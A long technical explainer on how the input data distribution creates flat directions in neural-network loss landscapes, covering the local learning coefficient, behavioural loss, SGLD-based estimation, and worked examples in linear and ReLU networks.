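# Loss-landscape degeneracy caused by the data distribution

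## Flat directions, the input distribution and the learning coefficient

A neural network's loss landscape is its loss, or error on some data, as a function of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Near the weights where training ends, the landscape usually has flat directions, along which the loss does not change, and others along which the loss rises more slowly than a quadratic. Both are called degeneracy. Some degeneracy comes from the network's design and some from the computation it carries out. Data-induced degeneracy exists only because of which inputs the data contain, and would disappear if we evaluated the same network on a richer set of inputs.

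The difference matters to two groups of researchers. Singular learning theorists use degeneracy to measure how complex a solution is. The statistician Sumio Watanabe developed their theory for models in which many weight settings give the same function. Mechanistic interpretability researchers, who try to reconstruct the algorithms inside trained networks, treat degeneracy either as a clue to internal structure or as something that obscures it.

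### A weight that multiplies zero

The smallest example is a model with two weights, f(x, w) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, trained on data where y = 3x₁ plus noise and x₂ is always 0. Training moves w₁ to 3. The weight w₂ multiplies zero on every example, so the gradient of the loss with respect to w₂ is zero, and without weight decay w₂ keeps its initial value. Any other value would give the same loss, so the landscape is flat in the w₂ direction, but the model has not learned that x₂ is irrelevant, or anything else about it.

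To see where the flatness comes from, write the loss as an average over an input distribution. The population loss is L(w) = E[−log p(y|x, w)], where the average runs over pairs (x, y) from the true distribution q(x, y) = q(y|x)q(x). With Gaussian noise of unit variance this is half the mean squared error plus a constant. Let s₁ and s₂ be the averages of x₁² and x₂², and suppose for simplicity that the two inputs are uncorrelated. Then the loss above its minimum is

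½ s₁(w₁ − 3)² + ½ s₂w₂².

The loss landscape depends on the data as well as the network, because s₁ and s₂ are properties of the data. When s₂ = 0, the second term vanishes and w₂ can take any value without changing the loss, but when x₂ varies, the loss curves upward in that direction and the best w₂ is 0.

Linear regression is a standard example of a regular model, meaning that different weights always give different predictions and the Fisher information matrix, which measures how precisely the data determine the weights, has no zero eigenvalues. In *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020) write that matrix as an average over q(x). For the two-weight model, it is the input second-moment matrix, the average of x times x-transpose, with s₁ and s₂ on its diagonal. If either input is always zero, the corresponding diagonal entry is zero and the model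 is singular. Degeneracy also depends on which part of a dataset is used. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that a model degenerate on its full training distribution likely has extra degeneracies on any subset of it.

### Measuring degeneracy by volume

Counting flat directions is too crude, because a direction can be flatter than quadratic without being flat. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, measure volume instead. Take a local minimum w∗ of the loss and a small ball around it, and let V(ε) be the volume of the weights in that ball whose loss exceeds L(w∗) by less than ε. As ε shrinks to zero,

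V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC), a positive rational number. The multiplicity m is a positive integer, and the logarithm disappears when m equals 1. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, interpret λ as the number of extra bits needed to halve an already small error.

In the two-weight model with both inputs varying, the low-loss region is an ellipse of area 2πε/√(s₁s₂). The area is proportional to ε, so λ = 1, half the number of weights. With x₂ fixed at 0, the region becomes a strip of width 2√(2ε/s₁), and its length is roughly the diameter of the ball regardless of ε. V(ε) therefore grows as ε^(1/2), and λ = 1/2. The sizes of s₁ and s₂ affect only the constant c. Even if x₂ varied by only a millionth, λ would still be 1; it drops to 1/2 only when the variation is exactly zero. More generally,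 Murfet and colleagues show that if the loss is locally a sum of d′ quadratic terms and does not depend on the remaining directions, then λ = d′/2.

For a single weight with loss w⁴, the weights with loss below ε fill an interval of length 2ε^(1/4), so the volume definition gives λ = 1/4. Counting curved directions would give zero, because the second derivative at the minimum is zero, even though every movement raises the loss and no direction is flat. Flat directions can also cross. The model f(x) = a·b·x with target zero has a loss proportional to a²b², which vanishes on both axes of the (a, b) plane. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, calculates that the area near the two axes where this loss is below ε is of order ε^(1/2) log(1/ε), which gives λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

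### Why a low coefficient counts as low complexity

The LLC owes its standing to a theorem about Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior distribution over weights and, after n examples, holds a posterior that puts more probability on weights that fit them. The free energy Fₙ is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model, averaged over its prior, assigns to the data. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, states its behaviour for large n:

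Fₙ = nLₙ(w∗) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a remainder that stays bounded.

Here Lₙ is the average loss on the n examples and w∗ is a best-fitting set of weights. In a regular model with d weights, the second term is (d/2) log n, the Bayesian information criterion's penalty on the number of parameters. In a singular model, λ replaces d/2. The formula can also be applied to a neighbourhood of one solution, using that solution's own coefficient. It then gives the posterior probability of that neighbourhood, and lower free energy means higher probability.

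In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) apply this to two competing solutions. If they have equal loss, the logarithm of the odds between them grows as the difference in their coefficients times log n. A difference of 1/2 makes the odds grow as √n, or roughly a thousand to one at a million examples, up to a constant factor. A difference in loss still dominates. At the same n, a loss advantage of 0.001 per example adds 1,000 to the log odds, while the coefficient adds about 7. The coefficient also determines how well the Bayesian prediction does on fresh data, where its expected error exceeds that of the best weights by λ/n to leading order. In the two-weight model, this excess is 1/(2n) when x₂ is always 0 and 1/n when it varies, because there is one weight to estimate instead of two when x₂ is always 0. The result holds only for fresh inputs from the same q.

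A solution with a low λ takes few bits to specify, carries a small penalty in model comparison and generalises well within its distribution. Singular learning theory calls such a solution simple in this sense, and the simplicity is relative to a particular model. Lau and colleagues illustrate this with an artificial one-weight model, f(x, w) = w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), which interpolates between the identity function f₁ and a random lookup table f₂. The coefficient λ is 1/2 for the identity function and 1/16 for the lookup table, even though the lookup table is more complicated by any ordinary standard.

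The theorem also assumes Bayesian updating, whereas networks learn by stochastic gradient descent. The evidence that the coefficient matters for networks trained this way is experimental. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on the CIFAR10 image set and found that higher learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum were each associated with a lower estimated local learning coefficient (LLC) and higher test accuracy. The data were the same throughout, so these differences reflect the solutions that training reached.

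Wang and Murfet studied a bracket-classification task that a small transformer can solve perfectly in two ways, by checking that brackets nest properly or by checking that there are equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. They reweighted the training examples to raise the LLC of one solution relative to the other. Retraining on the reweighted data changed the proportion of networks that learned each solution. This is decent evidence that the data distribution affects learning through the LLC, though, as they acknowledge, the step from the Bayesian posterior to gradient descent is still a hypothesis.

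In both experiments the coefficient differs between solutions, but in the two-weight model it is the same for all of them. With x₂ fixed at 0, the solutions have w₁ = 3 and any value of w₂, and all have λ = 1/2. The missing input lowers the coefficient equally for every solution, so it doesn't make the posterior favor any of them.

### Comparing a network with itself

The ordinary loss is an awkward tool for studying a given network on new inputs. Suppose training left w₂ at 0.7 and someone then evaluates the model on data in which x₂ varies. The weights are no longer at a minimum of the loss, and the LLC is not defined there. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced a replacement, the behavioural loss:

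B(w) = (1/n) Σ ‖f(x, w) − f(x, w∗)‖²,

where the sum runs over n stated inputs. It measures how far the outputs at weights w depart from those of the trained network, and it is zero at w∗ by construction, so w∗ is always a minimum even if training stopped early. Bushnaq and colleagues had a second reason for it. Two sets of weights can have the same average loss while computing different functions, if one does better on some examples and worse on others. Only weights that reproduce the network's outputs on every stated input have zero behavioural loss, so the coefficient under this loss is at least as high as under the training loss.

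The behavioural loss does not by itself remove data-induced degeneracy. For the two-weight model on the original data, it equals s₁(w₁ − 3)², which is still flat in w₂. But it needs no labels, so one can compute it on any inputs. On inputs where x₂ varies, it gains the term s₂(w₂ − 0.7)², and the learning coefficient rises from 1/2 to 1 although the network is unchanged. This increase directly measures how much of the flatness was due to the data.

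### Estimating the coefficient

For networks of realistic size nobody can compute the volume V(ε) directly. The estimator of Lau and colleagues uses a random sampler that wanders near w∗ and records how much the loss rises:

estimated λ = nβ × (average sampled loss − loss at w∗), with β = 1/log n.

The sampler draws weights with probability proportional to exp(−nβLₙ(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w∗‖²). The first term in the exponent makes low-loss weights more likely. The second keeps the samples near w∗, the solution under study, and the localisation strength γ sets how tightly.

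The two-weight model shows why this works. If the spring is weak compared with the pull of the loss, w₁ fluctuates around 3 with variance close to 1/(nβs₁). The loss rises on average by s₁/2 times that variance, or 1/(2nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives 1/2 whatever the value of s₁. The weight w₂ also fluctuates, with variance 1/γ, but this adds nothing to the estimate because its movements leave the loss unchanged. Without the spring, w₂ would drift indefinitely. A quartic direction contributes 1/4 by a similar calculation, so the estimator recovers the volume exponent there too.

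In practice the samples come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, or SGLD. Each step computes the gradient on a small random batch of data, moves the weights slightly downhill, pulls them slightly back toward w∗ and adds Gaussian noise. Small batches reduce the computation enough to make the method practical, but the sampling is no longer guaranteed to be unbiased, so Furman and Lau tested it. In a small network with two hidden layers, its estimates agreed almost exactly with those of a slower sampler that uses all the data at every step. They also tested it on deep linear networks, which multiply several weight matrices together with no nonlinearity between them and whose true coefficients are known from theory. The estimates matched the known values in networks with up to 100 million parameters. This strongly supports the estimator in linear networks, but nonlinear networks like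 ResNet18 have no known value to check against, so it is safer to compare their estimates with each other than to rely on the individual values.

### Other sources of flatness

A low coefficient can have causes other than missing inputs. One is symmetry in the architecture. In a transformer's attention head, for example, the output and value matrices affect the result only through their product, so many pairs of matrices are interchangeable. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) traces the connected valleys of loss landscapes to such symmetries, including rescaling a neuron's incoming weights and undoing the change in its outgoing weights.

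Redundancy in the network's computation also creates flat directions. If a neuron's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any value, as Levine notes in matrix form. Both kinds of flatness hold for every possible input, but data-induced flatness does not.

In real networks, degeneracy caused by the data can be hard to distinguish from degeneracy in the network itself. Bushnaq and colleagues show that two neurons which activate on exactly the same training inputs create extra freedom in the weights. This lowers the learning coefficient whether the neurons do the same job or the data lacks the inputs that would separate them.

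This is a problem for anyone who wants to use the LLC to study a network's internal structure. Wang and Murfet work from the hypothesis that the local posterior, the distribution the estimator samples from, encodes this structure, and *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that patterns in the data distribution come to be represented by computational structure in models. On that view, we would want the data to influence the coefficient. But in the two-weight model, the w₂ direction is flat at every point of the landscape, including the random initial weights, so learning cannot have produced the flatness. It is therefore unclear whether a coefficient that is low because of the data reflects what the network learned.

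## How the inputs alone make weights free to move

Inputs can leave weights free to move by occupying only a subspace of the input space, by lacking some feature altogether, or by never activating some part of the network. The amount of flatness this causes can be calculated with linear algebra, however one interprets the flatness. The free weights are easy to count in each case, but it is harder to say how much they lower the learning coefficient, because a network with more than one layer usually has flat directions on any data, and these partly overlap with the ones the data causes.

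### Inputs that fill only a subspace

Take a network whose first layer multiplies the input x by a matrix W, with one row for each of h hidden units and one column for each of d input dimensions. The rest of the network depends on x only through Wx. If the inputs in the data span only r of the d dimensions, there are d − r independent directions u with u·x = 0 for every input. Adding a multiple of u to a row of W leaves Wx unchanged on all the data, so the outputs and the loss don't change either. Each of the h rows can move independently in these d − r directions, so the weights can move in h(d − r) independent directions without changing the loss.

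The free directions for each row form the null space of the input second-moment matrix, Σ = E[xxᵀ]. For any u, uᵀΣu is the average of (u·x)², which is zero only if u·x = 0 with probability 1. The rank of Σ is r. In the two-weight model, h = 1, d = 2 and r = 1, so w₂ is the only free weight.

This argument holds for any activation function, network depth, labels and kind of loss. It also holds for any values of the weights, so the same directions stay free throughout training, as w₂ does in the two-weight model. Gradient descent without weight decay never moves the weights along these directions.

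The loss depends only on the part of W that acts on the r dimensions the inputs span. Up to a constant factor, the volume of low-loss weights is therefore the volume for a smaller network with r-dimensional inputs, multiplied by the volume of the free directions. The volume of the free directions stays the same as the loss threshold shrinks, so a network with d-dimensional inputs that span only r dimensions has the same learning coefficient as the smaller network. This lets us apply theorems about networks with full-rank inputs to data that lack some dimensions.

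The count h(d − r) assumes that each weight acts on one input. The first layer of a convolutional network slides a small filter across the image, so the number of free directions depends on the span of the patches the filter covers. A corner pixel that is always blank doesn't free a filter weight if that weight also multiplies brighter pixels elsewhere. Linear dependence among hidden activations frees weights in the next layer by the same argument, though that dependence can come from the network's own weights as well as from the data.

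### The role of the bias

A bias adds a constant to each hidden unit, which has the same effect as a weight on an extra input that always equals 1. We can therefore include biases by applying the same count to the extended vectors (x, 1). Let a be the dimension of the smallest flat set (a line, a plane or its equivalent in other dimensions, not necessarily through the origin) that contains all the inputs. This dimension equals the rank of the covariance matrix, which is computed like Σ but after subtracting the mean from the inputs. The extended vectors span a + 1 of d + 1 dimensions, so h(d − a) directions are free. This number differs from the count without biases only if the flat set misses the origin.

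Adding biases frees one more direction per hidden unit if the flat set misses the origin (a = r − 1), and none if it passes through the origin (a = r). Suppose x₂ in the two-weight model is always 1 instead of always 0. Without a bias, w₂ acts as one, and the data determine its value. With a bias b, the output depends on w₂ and b only through their sum, so raising one and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the output unchanged. The same problem occurs in ordinary regression with an intercept and an indicator variable for every category.

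### Why a curved surface frees nothing here

A low-dimensional set of inputs does not necessarily free any weights. Whether first-layer weights are free depends on the dimension of the smallest subspace containing the data, not on how many coordinates it takes to locate a point in the set. Points on the unit circle form a one-dimensional set, but they span the plane. If they are spread evenly around the circle, Σ is half the identity matrix and has rank 2, so no first-layer weight is free, with or without a bias. The curve (t, t², t³) also spans all three dimensions of its space.

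Curvature can still matter in other parts of a network. On the unit circle, x₁² + x₂² = 1, so a model that computes the squares of its inputs has a free direction in which the coefficients of both squares rise equally and the constant term falls by the same amount. Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, bounds the local learning coefficient for networks with smooth activation functions. One condition for the bound is that certain products of powers of the inputs are linearly independent. For the activation function tanh, these are the products of odd total degree, and the circle violates the condition because x₁³ + x₁x₂² equals x₁. Kurumadani leaves degenerate input distributions for separate treatment. A curved surface that spans the full space creates no free directions in the first layer's linear map, but there is no general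 formula for its effect on the local learning coefficient of the whole network.

### Features that never appear

If one feature is zero on every input, the free direction u lies along a coordinate axis, and the free directions in weight space are the h individual weights that connect that feature to the hidden units. This is a special case of inputs in a subspace, and here we can list the free weights without computing a null space.

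MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels per image. According to *Mini-batch learning of exponential family finite mixture models* (2019), 65 of them are zero in all 70,000 images. So in a fully connected network with 100 units in its first hidden layer, 6,500 of the 78,400 first-layer weights don't affect the output on any MNIST image.

The rank of the inputs may be lower than 719, since pixels that vary can still be linearly dependent. It also depends on which digits the data include. *Modularity Component Analysis versus Principal Component Analysis* (2015) reports that the matrix XᵀX, which is Σ up to a scale factor, has 644 positive eigenvalues for a subset containing the digits 1, 5 and 7, and 623 for a subset containing 1, 7 and 9. The same network with 100 hidden units would then have about 14,000 free directions in its first layer on the first subset and about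 16,100 on the second.

This degeneracy is easy to notice in classical statistics, where linear and quadratic discriminant analysis classify points by inverting covariance matrices. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (2025) notes that these methods cannot be used directly on MNIST because the edge pixels tend to share the same low intensity, which makes some features collinear. Gradient descent does not invert these matrices, so a neural network trains normally on the same images even though some of its weights are free to move.

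Vocabulary items work the same way as pixels. A language model stores a vector of p numbers for each token, which is a word or word fragment. Looking up a token's vector is equivalent to multiplying a matrix by an input with a 1 in that token's position and 0s elsewhere. The second-moment matrix of these inputs is diagonal, with the token frequencies as its diagonal entries, so its rank is the number of distinct tokens that occur in the data. Each absent token leaves p input weights free. In models that also learn a vector for each position in the text, the vectors for positions beyond the longest training text are free for the same reason.

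The output weights of an absent token are not free, however. The probabilities the model assigns to the tokens in its vocabulary add up to 1, so raising the score of a token that never occurs takes probability away from the tokens that do, which raises the loss. Some models use the same vectors for input and output, and in those models an absent token does not free any weights.

### Parts of the network that no input activates

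A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, outputs w·x + b when that number is positive and zero otherwise. If w·x + b is negative on every input, with some margin, the unit outputs zero on all the data, and researchers call it dead. Small changes to w and b leave the output at zero, and the outgoing weights have no effect because they multiply zero. A dead unit with d inputs, a bias and K outgoing weights therefore has d + 1 + K free directions.

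The incoming weights of a dead unit are free to move only until w·x + b turns positive for some input. Whether a unit is dead depends on the weights as well as the data, so two networks trained on the same data can have different numbers of dead units. Both networks still have the same h(d − r) free directions from a missing subspace.

A dead unit in the first layer is always a case of data-induced degeneracy if w is not zero, because some vector x would activate it. A dead unit in a later layer may not be, because its inputs are the outputs of earlier ReLUs, which are never negative. If its weights and bias are all negative, it stays off for every possible input, so the loss is flat in those weights whatever the data.

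Many units are active on some inputs and inactive on others. Leaving the bias aside, suppose a unit has d incoming weights and the inputs that activate it span rᵢ dimensions. Its weights can then move in d − rᵢ directions without changing its output on those inputs, and the loss stays the same until a move activates the unit on some other input. The value of rᵢ is 0 for a dead unit and r, the rank of the whole dataset, for a unit that is active on every input. A unit that responds only to a few similar inputs can have many more than d − r free directions.

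Units that are active on every input can also cause flatness, because they behave as linear units. For ReLUs in general, the only change that preserves the network's outputs on all data is rescaling a unit's incoming weights against its outgoing ones, which gives one direction per unit. If k units in a layer are always active, multiplying their incoming weights by any matrix close to the identity and their outgoing weights by its inverse also preserves the outputs, which gives k² directions. Always-active units are a special case of the neurons with identical activation patterns that Bushnaq and colleagues describe.

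The inputs can also free the weights in larger parts of a network. Suppose a branch contributes g(x)B(x) to the output, where g is a gate. If g is exactly zero on all the data, every weight in B can take any value without changing the loss. In a mixture-of-experts model, for example, a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, and the weights of any sub-network it never selects on the data are free. The gate has to be exactly zero, because if it only comes very close, as a sigmoid gate may, the weights behind it still affect the loss. Since the size of a curvature changes only the constant in the volume formula, a nearly closed gate generally lowers the learning coefficient no more than an open one.

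### The coefficient for linear regression

In linear regression we can convert the count of free weights directly into a learning coefficient. Let the model be y = Wx plus Gaussian noise, where W has m rows, one for each output, and d columns (m here is not the multiplicity of the volume formula). If W∗ is the true matrix, the loss above its minimum is half the average of ‖(W − W∗)x‖². Let s₁, …, s_r be the non-zero eigenvalues of Σ, and let c_ij be the component of row i of W − W∗ along the j-th eigenvector. The excess loss is then

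½ Σᵢ Σⱼ s_j c_ij², with i from 1 to m and j from 1 to r.

This is a sum of rm squares with positive coefficients, and the other m(d − r) coordinates of W do not appear in it. By Watanabe's result for regular models, each square contributes 1/2 to the coefficient, so

λ = rm/2.

With 100 inputs and 10 outputs, λ is 500 if the inputs span all 100 dimensions and 100 if they span only 20. The 80 missing dimensions leave 800 weights free to move, and λ falls by exactly half that number, 400, because this model has no other source of flatness.

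### A network with two layers

Adding a second layer changes the relation between free weights and the coefficient, even if the network stays linear. Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann (2021), in *Analytic Insights into Structure and Rank of Neural Network Hessian Maps*, studied deep linear networks with a squared loss. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and its rank is the number of independent directions in which the loss curves. They split it into two terms. The outer-product term is built from the first derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. The other term depends on the average product of the network's error and its input, and it vanishes when the network reaches the best linear fit. At that point the rank of the whole Hessian is the rank of the outer-product term, which is

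q(r + K − q).

Here r is the rank of the input second-moment matrix, K is the number of outputs, and q is the smallest of r, K and the widths of the hidden layers. The expression equals the number of independent ways to vary a K × r matrix while keeping its rank at q. Specifying q independent columns takes qK numbers. Each of the other r − q columns is a linear combination of those q, which takes q more numbers to specify.

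The formula assumes that every weight matrix has the largest rank its shape allows, which is true of random initial weights with high probability. Singh and his co-authors tested the formula by computing full Hessians in double precision for small networks. One network had hidden layers of 50, 20, 20 and 20 units and used CIFAR10 images. Its predicted and measured ranks agreed at every sample size, because the number of examples affects the rank only through the rank of the inputs.

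When r is below d, Singh and colleagues first re-express the inputs in r coordinates and shrink the first weight matrix to match, so their analysis leaves out the flat directions caused by missing input dimensions. The removed weights contribute only zeros to the Hessian, so the rank is also correct for the original network. To count the original network's flat directions, we have to add back the h(d − r) removed weights.

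A network with 100 inputs, 50 hidden units, 10 outputs and no biases has 5,500 weights, with 5,000 in its first matrix A and 500 in its second matrix B. If training reaches a target map BA of rank 10, and this map still has rank 10 on whatever subspace the inputs span, then q is 10 whether the inputs span 100 dimensions or 20.

| | Inputs span 100 dimensions | Inputs span 20 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
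| Weights | 5,500 | 5,500 |
| Directions freed by missing inputs, h(d − r) | 0 | 4,000 |
| Hessian rank, q(r + K − q) | 1,000 | 200 |
| Learning coefficient λ | 500 | 100 |
| All flat directions | 4,500 | 5,300 |

The coefficient λ is half the Hessian rank here because the target map has rank 10. B must therefore also have rank 10, so changes to A alone can produce any small change in the product BA. Near the solution, the loss is a quadratic function of only the 10r entries of BA, expressed in coordinates on the inputs' span. This is linear regression with 10 outputs, so λ is the same as for a single 10 × 100 matrix, even though the two-layer network has 4,500 more weights.

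The missing inputs free 50 × 80 = 4,000 directions, but the number of flat directions rises by only 800, from 4,500 to 5,300, because the other 3,200 were already flat. The matrix B maps 50 hidden units to 10 outputs, so it sends a 40-dimensional space of hidden activity to zero. A change to A that affects only those 40 dimensions does not change the output for any input. Such changes account for 40 × 80 = 3,200 of the freed directions, which leaves 10 × 80 = 800 new ones.

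How much of the flatness comes from the data depends on which cause we count first. If we count the missing inputs before the redundancy between layers, the data account for 4,000 of the 5,300 flat directions and redundancy for 1,300. If we count redundancy first, it accounts for 4,500 and the data for 800. The learning coefficient falls by 400 from full-rank inputs to inputs of rank r. This is half of 800, so comparing the two coefficients gives the smaller figure for the data. Subtracting h(d − r)/2, which is 2,000, from the full-rank coefficient of 500 would give a negative number, and a learning coefficient cannot be negative.

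The additional 800 flat directions already exist before training. Singh and colleagues also give a formula for the rank of the complete Hessian, and found experimentally that it holds exactly at random initial weights. In the example, the formula gives a rank of 1,900 when the inputs span 100 dimensions and 1,100 when they span 20, a difference of 800.

### Checking the coefficient against a known formula

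A two-layer linear network is what statisticians call reduced-rank regression, linear regression in which the coefficient matrix may not exceed a certain rank. It is one of the few neural networks with exactly known learning coefficients. As *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models* (2013) records, Aoyagi and Watanabe derived them in 2005. Liu and Suzuki (2024), in *Learning under Singularity*, tabulate the result for every possible rank of the target map. With r inputs, h hidden units, K outputs and a target of rank t, it reads:

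| Condition | λ |
|---|---|
| r + t > h + K | (hK − ht + rt)/2 |
| K + t > h + r | (hr − ht + Kt)/2 |
| h + t > r + K | rK/2 |
| none of these | rK/2 − (r + K − h − t)²/8, plus 1/8 if r + K + h + t is odd |

For the example with r = 100, the sum r + t is 110 and h + K is 60, so the top row applies and λ = (500 − 500 + 1,000)/2 = 500. With r = 20, h + t is 60 and r + K is 30, so λ = 20 × 10/2 = 100. Both values match those derived from the Hessian. For a smaller network with 3 inputs, 3 hidden units, 4 outputs and a target of rank 3, the formula gives 6, and Liu and Suzuki's numerical estimate was 6.329.

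Like the Hessian formula, these results apply once the missing input dimensions are removed. A related calculation in *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points* (2024) assumes linearly independent inputs, as does Kurumadani. Kurumadani's upper bound matches the known coefficients in the three cases with an explicit inequality, but it does not cover targets whose rank equals the smallest layer width. The example is such a target, so the 2005 formula is the relevant check.

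The formula also shows how strongly the effect of missing inputs depends on the target. Keeping 50 hidden units and 10 outputs, it gives these coefficients:

| Rank of the target map | λ with r = 100 | λ with r = 60 | λ with r = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 500 | 300 | 100 |
| 4 | 350 | 270 | 100 |
| 0 | 250 | 250 | 100 |

With a target of rank 10, each missing input dimension lowers λ by 5, half the number of outputs. When the target is zero, going from 100 input dimensions to 60 frees 2,000 weights but does not lower λ, because the network can produce the right output by setting B to zero. Every entry of A is then free whatever the inputs are, and only the 500 entries of B matter, which accounts for the coefficient of 250. Researchers rarely know the rank of the target in advance. *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models* describes how this makes model selection difficult,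 since the measure of complexity depends on the rank one is trying to find.

For targets of lower rank, the table lists the smallest coefficient among all the solutions, and half the Hessian rank may be smaller than that. For example, when the target has rank 4, r = 100, and A and B both have rank 4 at the solution, the loss curves in only 4(100 + 10 − 4) = 424 directions. Half of that is 212, but λ is 350. Many of the remaining directions have zero curvature but are not flat, because the loss rises as a higher power when several weights move together. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore use the Hessian rank only to bound the coefficient from below. In the example with a target of rank 10, half the Hessian rank equals the coefficient, because the loss is exactly quadratic in the directions that change it.

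### How much the causes overlap in a ReLU network

The large overlap in the example depends on the network being linear. Linear hidden units can mix freely, whereas ReLUs with different activation patterns can only be rescaled. For a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs, Singh and colleagues prove that the Hessian rank at the minimum is at most

k(r + K − 1),

where k is the number of hidden units that are active on at least some of the data. Each active unit contributes r incoming and K outgoing weights, minus one for rescaling. Hayashi and Watanabe (2016), in *Upper Bound of Bayesian Generalization Error in Non-Negative Matrix Factorization*, obtain the same count in a related model, which approximates a matrix by a product of two matrices without negative entries. With a single component and an M × N matrix, the coefficient is exactly (M + N − 1)/2. The ReLU bound assumes that the inputs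 activating each unit span as many dimensions as the whole dataset. At typical initial weights this holds once there are more than 2d examples.

Suppose the 50 hidden units in the example are ReLUs and each is active on some inputs. With r = 100, the rank is at most 50 × 109 = 5,450, so at least 50 directions have no curvature. With r = 20, the rank is at most 50 × 29 = 1,450, so at least 4,050 directions have none. If both bounds are attained, reducing r from 100 to 20 adds 50 × 80 = 4,000 directions without curvature, compared with 800 in the linear network. For deeper ReLU networks without dead units, Singh and colleagues found in experiments that the rank is at most the number of weights, minus the full h(d − r) for the missing inputs, minus one for each hidden unit.

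Dead units and missing inputs still free some of the same directions. If five of the 50 units are dead and r = 20, the bound becomes 45 × 29 = 1,305, and at least 4,195 directions have no curvature. The five dead units have 550 weights between them, but the guaranteed number of flat directions rises by only 145, because missing inputs had already freed 400 of those 550 directions and rescaling had freed 5.

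These bounds concern exact flatness, and Singh and colleagues expect them to be loose for measurable curvature. In their nonlinear networks, many eigenvalues of the Hessian were tiny but nonzero. For a ReLU network with hidden layers of 30 and 20 units, they kept only as many eigenvectors as the formula for linear networks predicts, and these reproduced the Hessian with an error of 0.002%. By this measure, the ReLU network had about as many strongly curved directions as a linear one, so most of the overlap returns if we count nearly flat directions as flat. The exact learning coefficient does not count nearly flat directions as flat, because it does not depend on the size of a nonzero curvature. *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (2025) treats exact coefficients for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. A sampling estimate may be lower than the exact value, because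 the pull toward w∗ can hide sufficiently weak curvature.

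## Inputs that never occur, were not sampled, or are rare

Changing a weight that matters for only one input in a million barely changes the average loss, and changing a weight that matters for no input doesn't change it at all. The exact learning coefficient differs sharply between these two cases, but the sampling estimates that researchers compute in practice are nearly the same.

### The exact coefficient depends on which inputs can occur

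In the two-weight model, the learning coefficient is lower only if x₂ is always 0. If x₂ is nonzero on just one input in a million, the coefficient is the same as if x₂ were nonzero on most inputs.

The same holds for any network under the behavioural loss. Let q and q′ be two input distributions with the same support, and suppose the ratio q′(x)/q(x) always lies between two positive constants a and b. The behavioural loss averages a quantity that is never negative, so

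a·B_q(w) ≤ B_q′(w) ≤ b·B_q(w).

Any weights with B_q below ε/b therefore have B_q′ below ε, and any weights with B_q′ below ε have B_q below ε/a. So the low-loss volume for q′ at threshold ε lies between the volumes for q at ε/b and ε/a. Dividing ε by a constant only changes the constant in front of ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1), so both distributions give the same λ and m. Lau and colleagues similarly bound one volume between two multiples of another to prove that a smooth, invertible change of coordinates leaves the coefficient unchanged.

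If the number of possible inputs is finite, as with token sequences up to a maximum length, any two distributions with the same support satisfy the condition. With continuous inputs, they may not satisfy it. For example, a model could output 1 when x exceeds w and 0 otherwise, with w∗ = 0. Its behavioural loss is the probability that x falls between 0 and w. If x is uniform on [−1, 1], this loss is |w|/2 and λ = 1. If x has density |x| on the same interval, the loss is w²/2 and λ = 1/2. The two distributions have the same support, but the ratio of the second density to the first goes to zero at x = 0, the decision threshold when w = w∗.

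### Why the training loss can behave differently

The training loss compares outputs with labels. When a network cannot fit every label, the input distribution affects the location and shape of the minimum.

Suppose a one-weight model outputs w² on every input, and the target is 1 on a fraction p of the inputs and −1 on the rest. The mean squared error is (w² − t)² plus a constant, where t = 2p − 1. At p = 0.5 the loss exceeds its minimum by w⁴, so λ = 1/4. At p = 0.6 the minimum moves to w² = 0.2, near which the loss is approximately quadratic, so λ = 1/2. The two datasets differ only in how often each kind of input occurs.

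At p = 0.4, the minimum is at w = 0, and the training loss exceeds its minimum value by 0.4w² + w⁴, which gives λ = 1/2. The behavioural loss at the same point is w⁴, which gives λ = 1/4. This is an exception to Bushnaq and colleagues' rule that the behavioural coefficient is never lower than the training coefficient. It occurs because the model's remaining errors add the 0.4w² term to the training loss but not to the behavioural loss.

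This complication disappears if the trained network matches the true average label on every input. With Gaussian noise, the training loss minus its minimum is then half the behavioural loss, so input frequencies do not affect the training loss's coefficient either.

### Missing from the sample

Researchers evaluate losses on finite samples, and a sample may lack inputs that the distribution contains. A feature with frequency p is absent from n independent inputs with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np). For a one-in-a-million feature, this probability is about 90% with 100,000 inputs and less than 0.01% with ten million. If a feature does not appear in n inputs, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its frequency is below about 3/n.

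A small sample also leaves weights free even when it is not missing any particular feature. Bushnaq and colleagues write the Hessian of the behavioural loss at w∗ as a sum of rank-one matrices, one for each output on each input. Each matrix is the gradient of that output multiplied by its own transpose. With n inputs and K outputs, the Hessian's rank is at most nK, so a network with N weights has at least N − nK directions without curvature, however varied the underlying distribution is. If the nK gradients are linearly independent, the coefficient computed on the sample is exactly nK/2.

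In the linear network with 5,500 weights and 10 outputs, a sample of 20 inputs allows at most 200 curved directions. A distribution that spans only 20 dimensions gives the same number, so we cannot tell from the Hessian rank on this sample whether the sample is too small or the distribution is low-dimensional. Reaching the full rank of 1,000 takes at least 100 inputs. The ReLU version has up to 5,450 curved directions, and reaching that maximum takes at least 545 inputs.

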